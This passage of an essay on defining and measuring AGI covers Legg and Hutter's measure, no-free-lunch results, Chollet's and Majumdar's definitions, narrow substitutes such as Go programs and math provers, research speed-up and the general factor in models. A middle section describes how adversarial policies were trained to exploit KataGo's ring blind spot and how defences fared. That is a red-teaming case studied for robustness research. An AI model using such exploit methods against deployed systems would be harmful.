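Here *π* is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far, and Υ(*π*) is its universal intelligence. Each *μ* is an environment, and Σ adds up the results for every environment a computer could simulate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 3-bit program gets a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program about 1/1,000.

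The formula needs weights because there are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best bet. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter argue that an intelligent agent should bet on the simple rule, so the measure has to reward that bet on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper, accepts the emphasis on good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

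The formula gives sensible results for simple agents. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because it fails in almost every environment except chess. A simple program that records which actions brought rewards, and usually repeats the best ones, scores higher. Legg and Hutter raise the possibility that some learning programs would outscore people, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

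Nobody can calculate the score, however, because confirming that a program is the shortest for an environment means ruling out every shorter one. There is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually produce the right output or run for ever. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to randomness, which mathematicians can define even though no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. Researchers could approximate the score by trying an agent on a large sample of environments, but Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test this way "is not straightforward".

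For a threshold, the weights are a bigger problem than the calculation, because nearly all of an agent's score comes from environments far simpler than any that a government worries about. Suppose the shortest description of chess takes 1,000 bits. Perfect chess would then add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a decimal with about 300 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Real computer networks are more complicated than chess, so an AI could become very good at breaking into them with hardly any change in its universal intelligence.

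### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it. One machine might have a built-in command for something that takes a page of code on another. Legg and Hutter therefore measure *K* on a particular "reference machine", and they admit that agents' relative scores can depend on which machine is chosen.

Suppose only two environments count, a maze and a card game. On machine P the maze takes 1 bit to describe and the card game takes 5, while on machine Q the lengths are reversed. An agent gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds in an environment and 0 if it fails.

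| | Machine P | Machine Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the maze | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.03 |
| Weight of the card game | 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.03 | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 |
| Score of an agent that succeeds only in the maze | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Score of an agent that succeeds only at cards | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Score of an agent that succeeds at both | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The maze agent is sixteen times as intelligent as the card agent on machine P, and the ratio is reversed on machine Q.

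*K* itself can change only by a limited amount. A translator program lets Q run anything written for P, so a description on Q is at most the translator's length longer than on P. A 100-bit translator makes practically no difference to a million-bit description. But *K* is an exponent in Legg and Hutter's formula, so 100 extra bits divide an environment's weight by about 10³⁰.

The agent that succeeds at both scores 0.53 on either machine. This suggests calling one agent more general than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some, whatever the environments' weights, but by that definition no agent is more general than another across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment leads both to the point where they first act differently,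 then rewards one for ever and never rewards the other. Another environment does the reverse.

Leike and Hutter also showed how badly the choice of reference machine can distort the scores. AIXI, the theoretical agent that plans with every computable model of its surroundings, gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. They imagine an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. One reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. With a suitable choice of machine, even an agent that does nothing can get as close as you like to the top score.

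Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude them. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by how long a translator each one needs to imitate the others, but his calculation has no solution. We could allow only machines that need a short translator to imitate some standard machine, but we would then have to decide which machine is standard. This requirement wouldn't help much either, because Leike and Hutter describe a machine that needs at most ten extra bits to run any program written for the original, yet makes AIXI follow an arbitrary rule unless it expects less than, say, a thousandth of the maximum reward from doing so.

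Legg and Hutter expected the ranking of very capable agents to change little between *simple* machines. The 2015 result doesn't refute that, but it does show that mathematics alone doesn't determine the weights. Someone has to choose a machine, and will probably choose one that looks simple to a human programmer. The measure would still depend on people much less than a comparison with human test scores does.

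### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

A better-known objection, which Goldfeder and colleagues share, is that no learning method can be general, because it must lose on some problems whatever it gains on others. This objection rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s.

Suppose a neighbour's light has been off for three nights and two people guess about the fourth. One guesses that it will stay off, and the other that it will come on *because* it has been off so far. If every possible sequence of four nights is equally likely, "off, off, off, off" is exactly as likely as "off, off, off, on", so each has a 50% chance of being right. The same holds for longer sequences and cleverer methods. Every method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen when its results are averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

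Scientists often try several methods on data they have held back and then choose the one that did best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that, on average over all possible problems, choosing the method that did worst would work just as well.

All of this depends on the equal weighting. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for search problems, such as finding the highest point on a map. Search methods do equally well only if the set of problems includes every version of each map made by shuffling the heights among its points, and each version is as likely as the original. Shuffling a map of hills this way nearly always produces noise. Real sets of problems are unlikely to meet this condition. Points near a summit are usually high, so a climber who keeps going uphill will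 usually beat one who wanders at random.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. A random string of bits has less than one chance in 500,000 of having a description at least 20 bits shorter than itself. Real data usually compress much further, because the world is full of patterns. To test whether very different kinds of data share some of this structure, they arranged tables of airline delays and online clicks as if they were pictures and trained neural networks designed for vision on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks learned well enough for Goldblum and colleagues to prove limits on their errors with new records. They also found that language models assign higher probability to simple sequences even before training. A single method biased towards simple answers can therefore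 handle many kinds of real problem.

This weakens another argument by Goldfeder and colleagues, that a system with finite energy to spread over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. The argument depends on every task needing its own share, but someone who has learned arithmetic for accounting doesn't have to learn it again for carpentry.

Wolpert would object to part of this reply. He weights all problems equally only as a mathematical tool, and never claimed that they are equally likely. He also points out that a method does well only if its biases match the structure the world actually has, so showing that the world has some structure isn't enough. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, proved that some methods beat others once simpler problems get more weight. Wolpert answers that they assumed the weighting that produces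 this result.

He is right that logic can't prove the world is simple. But this is the old problem of induction, and it applies to medicine and physics as much as to AGI. Anyone who trusts a drug because it worked in a trial is assuming that the future will follow the patterns of the past. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind equal weighting "misguided" for any real situation, and *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) limits intelligence to problems that arise in worlds with regularities. The theorems rule out a learner that would do well in every conceivable world, but a learner could still be general across the problems in this one.

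### Chollet's definition

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) includes such a limit, defining a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a particular scope of tasks. He thinks skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by writing their own solutions into a program or by giving the program enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI's system for the video game *Dota 2*, for example, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, though only at a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people who weren't champions to find ways to beat it reliably.

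Chollet therefore adjusts for how a system got its skill. The system's priors are the relevant knowledge it has before it starts, and its experience is the information it gets from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system and its developers could prepare for. In simplified form, the system's intelligence on a task is the generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience.

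Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game with a difficulty of 60, and both begin with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 20 units of experience and scores 60/(10 + 20), or 2, while the other needs 110 and scores 60/(10 + 110), or 0.5. Nobody can calculate these amounts exactly, because Chollet defines them with the same mathematics of program length that Legg and Hutter used.

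The formula doesn't mention people, but a fair test for comparing machines with people should draw only on knowledge that both have. People can't put aside what they are born with or learn as infants, such as the ideas that objects persist, that some things move with a purpose, and that small groups can be counted. Chollet built these human priors into ARC, the set of visual puzzles he published with his definition. A machine that started with different priors might do badly on the puzzles even if it learned efficiently.

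The choice of priors can make a big difference to people's scores too. People can draw something close to the shortest route through a few dots on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining dot. They are also good at packing flat shapes together, much worse at packing solid ones, and effectively unable to pack four-dimensional ones, so a test that used only four-dimensional shapes would make humans look very narrow.

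Someone also has to choose the scope. Chollet thinks that valuing one scope over another is entirely subjective. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness, which lets people swim, climb and play basketball but would not help them on the surface of Venus. He sees general intelligence as a spectrum within a scope, and considers AGI "in an absolute sense" an unsound goal.

It is also unclear whether "intelligence" means efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, includes doubts that the everyday idea reduces to efficient learning, though it treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. Legg and Hutter argue that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving wouldn't be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. But they were talking about computing resources, and their own measure rewards agents that learn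 quickly from data, so they are fairly close to Chollet on learning efficiency.

### An artificial scientist

Michael Timothy Bennett, who ties intelligence to efficient adaptation in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, describes AGI as an artificial scientist.

Science is a good test of generalisation because nobody can specify in advance what a scientist will need to learn. An artificial scientist would have to propose explanations, choose experiments that could tell them apart, and revise its views in light of the results. Evaluators could ask it to predict the outcomes of experiments that nobody had run yet, then use the actual outcomes to judge whether it passed, without comparing it with a person.

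This makes AGI a demanding threshold. Most people aren't scientists, and an AI might be able to find flaws in unfamiliar software long before it could run a research programme. Bennett's definition also requires someone to decide how many sciences a machine must master to be general, since one that could investigate proteins but not economies would be an artificial biologist.

### The relativity theorems

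In *The Relativity of AGI*, Angshul Majumdar argues that nobody can define AGI without specifying the tasks. He calls an agent AGI only relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory.

The agent must then meet nine conditions. The most important is breadth: reaching a set score on all but a small share of the tasks. Others include learning from limited practice, combining skills and judging its own chances of success. Two conditions are badly suited to a warning threshold. The agent must do better with external tools than without them, so an agent that was already perfect without tools wouldn't qualify. It must also obey a set of constraints. If these include safety rules, an extremely capable system that kept breaking them wouldn't count as AGI, even though a warning threshold should detect such a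 system.

Majumdar presents seven theorems. The assumptions in the right-hand column limit what follows from them.

| Theorem | Important assumption |
|---|---|
| An agent can be AGI for one distribution of tasks and not for another | A distribution may consist of a single task |
| A small change in the distribution can cost an agent its AGI status | The agent fails at some task, and the change exceeds the failure rate that the definition tolerates |
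| There is a limit to the expected gap between scores on practice tasks and on new ones | Both sets of tasks come from the same distribution |
| An agent's lowest average over all distributions equals its score on its worst task | The number of tasks is finite |
| No agent is robust to every kind of change in its tasks | The definition tolerates no failures at all |
| No finite set of observations can settle an agent's status for every distribution | The evaluator knows nothing about the distribution in advance |
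| No program can always tell from an agent's code whether it is AGI | The program must be right about every possible agent |

Some of these results are weaker than they sound. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks, and an agent currently never fails. If a task it can't do starts to come up 6% of the time, the agent no longer qualifies, but if the task comes up only 1% of the time, it still does. The "arbitrarily small" changes Majumdar describes can disqualify only agents that are already at the limit.

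The robustness theorem has a worse version of the same problem. Majumdar states it for any tolerated failure rate below 100%, but his proof works only when the rate is zero. With a tolerance of 5%, an agent that has trouble with 1% of the altered tasks still passes.

The theorem about worst tasks is correct, but it doesn't rule out an agent that is AGI for every distribution. An agent that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three tasks will average only 0.1 if the distribution contains only the third task. But an agent that scores at least 0.7 on all three will average at least 0.7 for any distribution over them.

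The result about practice tasks is encouraging. The expected gap between an agent's scores on practice tasks and on new tasks from the same distribution is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *n* is the number of practice tasks and *I* measures how much information the agent has absorbed about those particular tasks. If *I* is 50 and *n* is 10,000, the gap is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that hasn't memorised its practice tasks should therefore do about as well on new ones. Majumdar concludes nearly the opposite, that a small *I* makes the observed gains unreliable, but this doesn't follow from the formula. The theorem doesn't show how well an agent would do on a *different* distribution of tasks, which is the harder test of general reasoning.

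Evaluators also don't need to judge every distribution at once. If an agent fails 6% of the tasks in the distribution they care about, they have a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one failure in a random sample of 100 tasks. They will struggle only when the agent is borderline or when the test tasks differ from the ones it later encounters.

The last theorem applies Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science that no program can read the code of every other program and always tell whether its behaviour has some property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, no program can always tell whether another will ever print the number 7, but programmers can still test their software. With a finite number of tasks and a time limit on each, an evaluator could in principle run the agent on all of them. Majumdar infers that an AI couldn't improve itself by a process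 that relied on certifying its successors as AGI. But a self-improving AI would need only good evidence that each new version was better at the tasks that mattered.

### Is generality arbitrary or only relative?

Majumdar is still right that an agent is general relative to some set of tasks. He also says that when nobody has specified the tasks, it is a "category error" to treat AGI as a milestone that AI will reach on some date. Yet many useful measurements are also relative. A hybrid car may use less fuel than a diesel in town and more on the motorway, so which is more economical depends on the mix of roads. Regulators choose a standard mix and publish the results, and few drivers conclude that fuel economy is arbitrary. A lorry that uses more fuel than either car on every road is less economical whatever mix they choose.

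Generality would be arbitrary if reasonable choices of tasks gave unrelated rankings of systems. Leike and Hutter proved that *some* choice of task weights can put almost any agent near the top, but a fuel test could also put almost any car near the top if 99.9% of the driving took place on one unusual road. To find out whether reasonable choices give similar rankings, researchers have to test real systems on many different sets of unfamiliar problems.

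People have to decide which problems matter, but a definition of generalisation can depend on human interests without depending on human abilities. For example, people measure earthquakes because they destroy houses, but magnitude isn't a comparison with anything humans can do. The circularity Goldfeder and colleagues object to arises only when human performance is the standard.

A government worried about attacks on power networks could use this kind of definition. Its evaluators might build fifty control systems with unusual designs, keep them secret from AI developers, and measure how many an AI could break into within a day using only the manuals. They would have to set a pass mark and a limit on computing power, but they wouldn't need a human score. The test would cover a narrower range of abilities than AGI, but it would still measure generalisation because the AI would never have seen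 the designs. The evaluators would need to keep building new systems, since details of the old ones could end up in a later model's training data.

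## Which capabilities can be reached without general reasoning

An AI that broke into all fifty of those control systems might still lack general reasoning, because it could have got in by substitution, which means reaching a result with different abilities from those humans use for it. If AI can reach most dangerous or useful capabilities this way, AGI isn't necessary for them, and the absence of AGI gives little assurance that AI lacks the dangerous ones.

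People have often guessed wrong about which capabilities require general reasoning. Researchers call a task "AI-complete" if they think only a generally intelligent machine could do it, and their lists have included translation and recognising what is in a picture. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov.

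### Search in place of judgement

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes the two parts of a program like Deep Blue. A search function works through the possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, and an evaluation function scores each resulting position. The program then works backwards from the scores to find the best first move, on the assumption that each side will choose whatever is best for itself.

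Suppose a move wins the opponent's queen but allows checkmate on the next turn. A grandmaster may sense the danger at a glance. A program that judges positions only by counting pieces can't, but it will still avoid the move because its search reaches the checkmate. The further it searches, the less it depends on its judgement of positions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a crude judgement of each one was enough. If it had been limited to the few that Kasparov could consider each second, it would almost certainly have lost.

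Go was harder than chess because a player typically has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead therefore means examining 3.9 billion positions in Go and 1.5 million in chess. From 2006 programmers did better with a method that samples some continuations instead of trying them all, but Plaat says progress stalled at the level of a strong amateur. AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks trained to judge positions, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. So search couldn't entirely replace judgement in Go, but the program only needed judgement about Go.

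### A blind spot in superhuman Go

Lee later called such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated". *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) quotes this remark, then describes how an amateur defeated KataGo, a program even stronger than AlphaGo.

The method comes from *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, but Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, by having it play KataGo repeatedly. The adversary had access to KataGo's response to any position, but not to its inner workings. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it was winning often enough.

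The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching, and a simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped it. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary, which won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo using about 4,000 steps of search per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than any human. With ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on good hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The second adversary loses to human amateurs.

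The adversary's one winning strategy is to get the Go program KataGo to build a large, connected group of stones in the shape of a ring, then surround the ring and capture it by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the study, learned the trick from records of the adversary's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. He also won after giving a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start. Wang and colleagues say a human professional with that advantage would virtually never lose. Without such a trick, people do much worse. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player,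 beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after receiving a two-stone head start. He had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring-shaped positions to its training. The improved program nearly always beat the old adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary a little further and it began winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested stronger defences, each against newly trained adversaries.

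| Defence | Adversary's wins | KataGo's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| More practice, to December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice that included the newer attacks, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A new program with a different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences did make attacks require more computation. But a beginner can learn to defend against the trick from a short explanation, and the variations look much alike to a human. KataGo trained on many examples without learning the general idea, probably because ring-shaped groups are rare when it plays itself.

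Knowing when a group is about to be captured seems essential to playing Go, yet KataGo became superhuman without being able to do this reliably for groups that form a ring. It judges almost every group in ordinary games correctly, so it lacks only a small, unusual part of the skill. This is a good example of partial generalisation, because KataGo handles new positions of familiar kinds extremely well, which is enough to beat professionals who don't know how to exploit the weakness.

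### Proteins and hurricanes

The protein-structure predictor AlphaFold relies on a different kind of substitution. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and biologists could spend months or years working out a single shape in the laboratory. AlphaFold learned from the shapes they had already found. It also compares versions of a protein from many species, because two parts of the chain that tend to change together are often close to each other in the folded shape. It can predict the shape without simulating each step of the folding or using information about the protein's function. In 2020 it won the field's main blind contest by a wide margin, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

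Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from past weather in a similar way. AFP reported in November 2026 that its three-day forecasts were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, and that the US National Hurricane Center ranked it among its best tools. The meteorologist Michael Lowry found that for most of the 2026 season it predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days. Human forecasters still issue the warnings, and they can weigh this model against others.

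These successes relied a lot on general reasoning by people. Scientists chose the problems, collected decades of data and designed the programs, and people would have to repeat much of that work for each new field. A general reasoner could do that work itself. But a government that wants to know whether a capability can arrive before AGI has to assume that capable people will help develop it.

The contrast with Go also suggests that narrow systems are likely to struggle against opponents who can study their mistakes and exploit them. A hurricane doesn't change course in response to a forecasting model's errors, so a narrow system may be excellent at predicting nature and still fail against people who have time to look for its weaknesses.

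### Mathematics went the other way

The best evidence against relying on narrow systems comes from mathematics, where they led in 2024 but were later overtaken. Google DeepMind entered two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. People first translated the problems into formal languages, mainly Lean, which lets a computer check every step of a proof. AlphaProof then searched for proofs much as DeepMind's game programs searched for moves. Together the two programs scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants get nine hours for all six.

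At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning model scored 35 out of 42, just enough for gold. A version of Gemini, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model, got the same score. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

General-purpose models then moved on to research. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on problems that people have solved but whose solutions are unpublished, so the answers can't have been in any system's training data. For the third batch, in October 2026, each system had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help, with a penalty for wrong answers. About thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them.

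GPT-6 Astra solved seven math problems on its own, for a total of $36, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil, a harness that calls Astra and several other models, solved nine, for $1,888. In the previous batch, ProofCouncil solved seven and OpenAI's entry, the older ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved five. After that batch, Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* described language models as useful but deeply flawed assistants.

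A third entry, Humanize, solved none of the problems, although it also ran on a general-purpose model, the freely downloadable Kimi K3. Breadth alone isn't enough for research mathematics. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists only general-purpose language models behind the five entries, so the test doesn't show how a specialised prover with similar funding would have done.

OpenAI's results that month covered far more problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. It soon withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. They estimate very roughly that each result took $100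 to $1,000 of computing, too little for the model to have used huge teams of AI agents.

Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, though three weeks earlier Thane Ruthenis had dismissed AI mathematics as counterexamples and other laborious constructions. Most of the new results proved or disproved general statements. They could still be routine combinations of known ideas, which is hard for outsiders to judge because OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten problems.

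There are good reasons to think breadth helps with mathematics. Mathematicians have written most of what they know in ordinary language and only a small part of it in Lean, so a model that reads papers has far more to learn from. Proofs in one field can also depend on ideas from another. Fermat's last theorem is about whole numbers, but Andrew Wiles proved it by studying elliptic curves. Even AlphaProof wasn't completely specialised, since its makers used a version of Gemini to translate practice problems into Lean.

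### Necessary, or only the cheapest route?

The success of general-purpose models at mathematics doesn't show that it requires general reasoning. They may just be the cheapest way to build a system that can do it. A company can spread the cost of one large model over customers who want help with law, code and medicine, but it has to justify the cost of a specialised prover through mathematics alone. AlphaProof came within a point of a gold medal, and nobody knows how good it would be by now if Google DeepMind had spent as much on it as on Gemini. Specialisation is cheap in Go, where KataGo's largest networks take up less than a gigabyte.

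Governments need to know whether general reasoning is the only route to a dangerous capability or just the cheapest, because someone who badly wants the capability may pay for a more expensive route. The distinction matters less as the other routes get more expensive. Ruthenis's infinite flowchart could in theory do anything, but nobody can build it, and a specialised system that cost more than the world economy wouldn't be a real alternative either.

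Many successful systems combine the two routes. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes agents in which a language model writes proofs and the proof checker Lean rejects the faulty ones. As in chess, a lot of search made up for unreliable judgement. The best agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. A much simpler agent that only alternated between writing and checking proofs solved the same nine Erdős problems, but it cost more on the hardest ones.

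People also disagree about whether language models reason generally, so it is unclear which side of the argument the models support. If the models do reason generally, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas would say, then general reasoning reached mathematics first. If they don't, as Ruthenis believes, then mathematics is the most impressive case so far of something else substituting for general reasoning, and AGI is necessary for even less than chess and Go suggest. Either way, AGI is a poor warning of research-level mathematics, because it arrived years too early on the first view and hasn't arrived at all on the second.

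A "general-purpose" model is useful for many tasks, but it may not be able to solve kinds of problem it wasn't trained for. Developers train their models intensively on mathematics, partly because a computer can often check the answers, so a broad model may contain something close to a specialised mathematics system. However, ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra also did very well on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar.

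AI is far from finishing mathematics, whichever side is right. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs 68 Erdős problems, which Bloom had chosen from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. Each AI had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write its proofs in Lean. Astra solved about two of the problems (3%). The hardest problems may still be within reach, since Leech and colleagues judged at least three of OpenAI's October results to be at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

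### How much partial automation speeds up research

Many people consider research, especially research on AI, the most important capability. A simple calculation shows how much the work left to people limits the speed-up in research from AI.

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI can do 80 days' worth of it at 100 times their speed. The automated part now takes 0.8 days and the rest still takes people 20, so the project takes 20.8 days, and research is about 4.8 times as fast. In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work at *s* times human speed,

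speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work automated | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If 80% of research tasks were automated, even an infinitely fast AI could only make research five times as fast. But if AI works at 100 times human speed, going from 80% to 95% automated more than triples the speed-up, and going from 95% to 99% triples it again. Research could therefore accelerate suddenly even if AI took over the remaining tasks one by one, without any sudden change in how generally it reasoned.

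The formula holds the human part of the work constant, but that part could grow because someone has to check what the AI produces. If checking took 10 days, the project would take 30.8 days and the speed-up would fall to 3.2. The human part could also shrink if the AI's work replaced some of it. Suppose that people spend 15 of their 20 days deciding which of ten approaches to try. An AI that needs 0.8 days per approach could try all ten in 8 days. With the other 5 days of human work, the project would take 13 days, a speed-up of 7.7, even though the AI cannot tell which approach is promising. This works only if people can easily recognise the approach that succeeded.

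The effects measured so far are smaller. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing, as the arithmetic predicts when AI speeds up only part of the work.

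AI companies may be further ahead. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The formula would give about the same speedup if AI had taken over half of the work at 100 times human speed. The comparison is loose, because AI may not explain the whole increase, and faster work doesn't always bring equally fast progress. Still, Anthropic set its threshold for dramatic acceleration at roughly double the pace of progress, and AI could plausibly reach it while people still did a large part of the research.

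### A test for other capabilities

These cases suggest three questions to ask about any capability. Can someone specify the goal precisely? Can a system search for solutions, either by trying huge numbers of them or by learning from plentiful examples? Can it check whether a solution works? If all three answers are yes, and none of these steps requires much knowledge from other domains, a narrow system may well achieve the capability.

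| Capability | Specify | Search | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicting a protein's shape | Yes | Yes, from known shapes | Yes, in a laboratory |
| Proving a given theorem | Yes, in Lean | Yes, but the number of possible proofs is vast | Yes |
| Finding flaws in a program | Mostly | Yes | Yes, by trying the attack |
| Choosing what to research | Hardly | Partly | Often only years later |
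| Taking power from people who resist | Only vaguely | With little chance to practise | Only by trying |

Even the easier cases can depend on outside knowledge. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, when it had found solutions that other people had already published. Checking the proofs couldn't have shown that they were already published.

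A yes to all three questions doesn't mean that a narrow system will be cheap or that anyone will build it soon. The problems in FrontierMath Erdős are easy to specify and check, yet Astra failed nearly all of them. A no is even weaker evidence, because it may just mean that nobody has found a substitute for general reasoning yet. Hofstadter was wrong about chess even though a win is easy to specify and check, and translation looked hopeless for narrow systems until programmers found that these systems could learn it from millions of translated sentences.

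The test is most useful when applied to each part of a capability separately. Judging by all three questions, finding a flaw in a hospital's software seems possible without general reasoning. Persuading an employee to reveal a password, or working out which records would be worth stealing, seems much less so. An AI acting alone would have to do all of this, but a human criminal could do the parts that need general reasoning and leave the rest to a narrow system. AGI is therefore a less useful warning sign for what people might do with AI than for what AI might do alone.

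## Whether AI abilities rise together

Deep Blue could only play chess, and AlphaFold could only predict protein structures. In general-purpose models, abilities seem to improve together, since a new model is usually better than the last at mathematics, law and code. We should expect this if general reasoning is a single ability, but other things could produce the same pattern.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. Correlation measures this tendency: it is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when there is no such tendency, and negative when one set tends to fall as the other rises. Across a wide range of tests, people's scores correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. Spearman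 attributed the tendency to a general factor, a single dimension on which people differ that affects their scores on every test.

Principal component analysis is a common way to look for such a dimension. It gives each test a weight and adds up the weighted scores, choosing the weights that make the totals differ as much as possible between test-takers. This total is the first component. The second component does the same with the differences that remain, and so on. If every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*, and *r* isn't negative, the first component's share of the variation across *K* tests is

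share = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

With four tests, the share is 92.5% if *r* is 0.9 and 62.5% if *r* is 0.5. It is still 25% if the tests are unrelated, so a percentage means little without a comparison to what chance would produce. Factor analysis, a related method, is meant to exclude variation specific to one test, so percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

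### How strong the general factor is in AI

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed language models' test scores the way researchers analyze people's scores on intelligence tests. They started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Scores on every pair of the 12 tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

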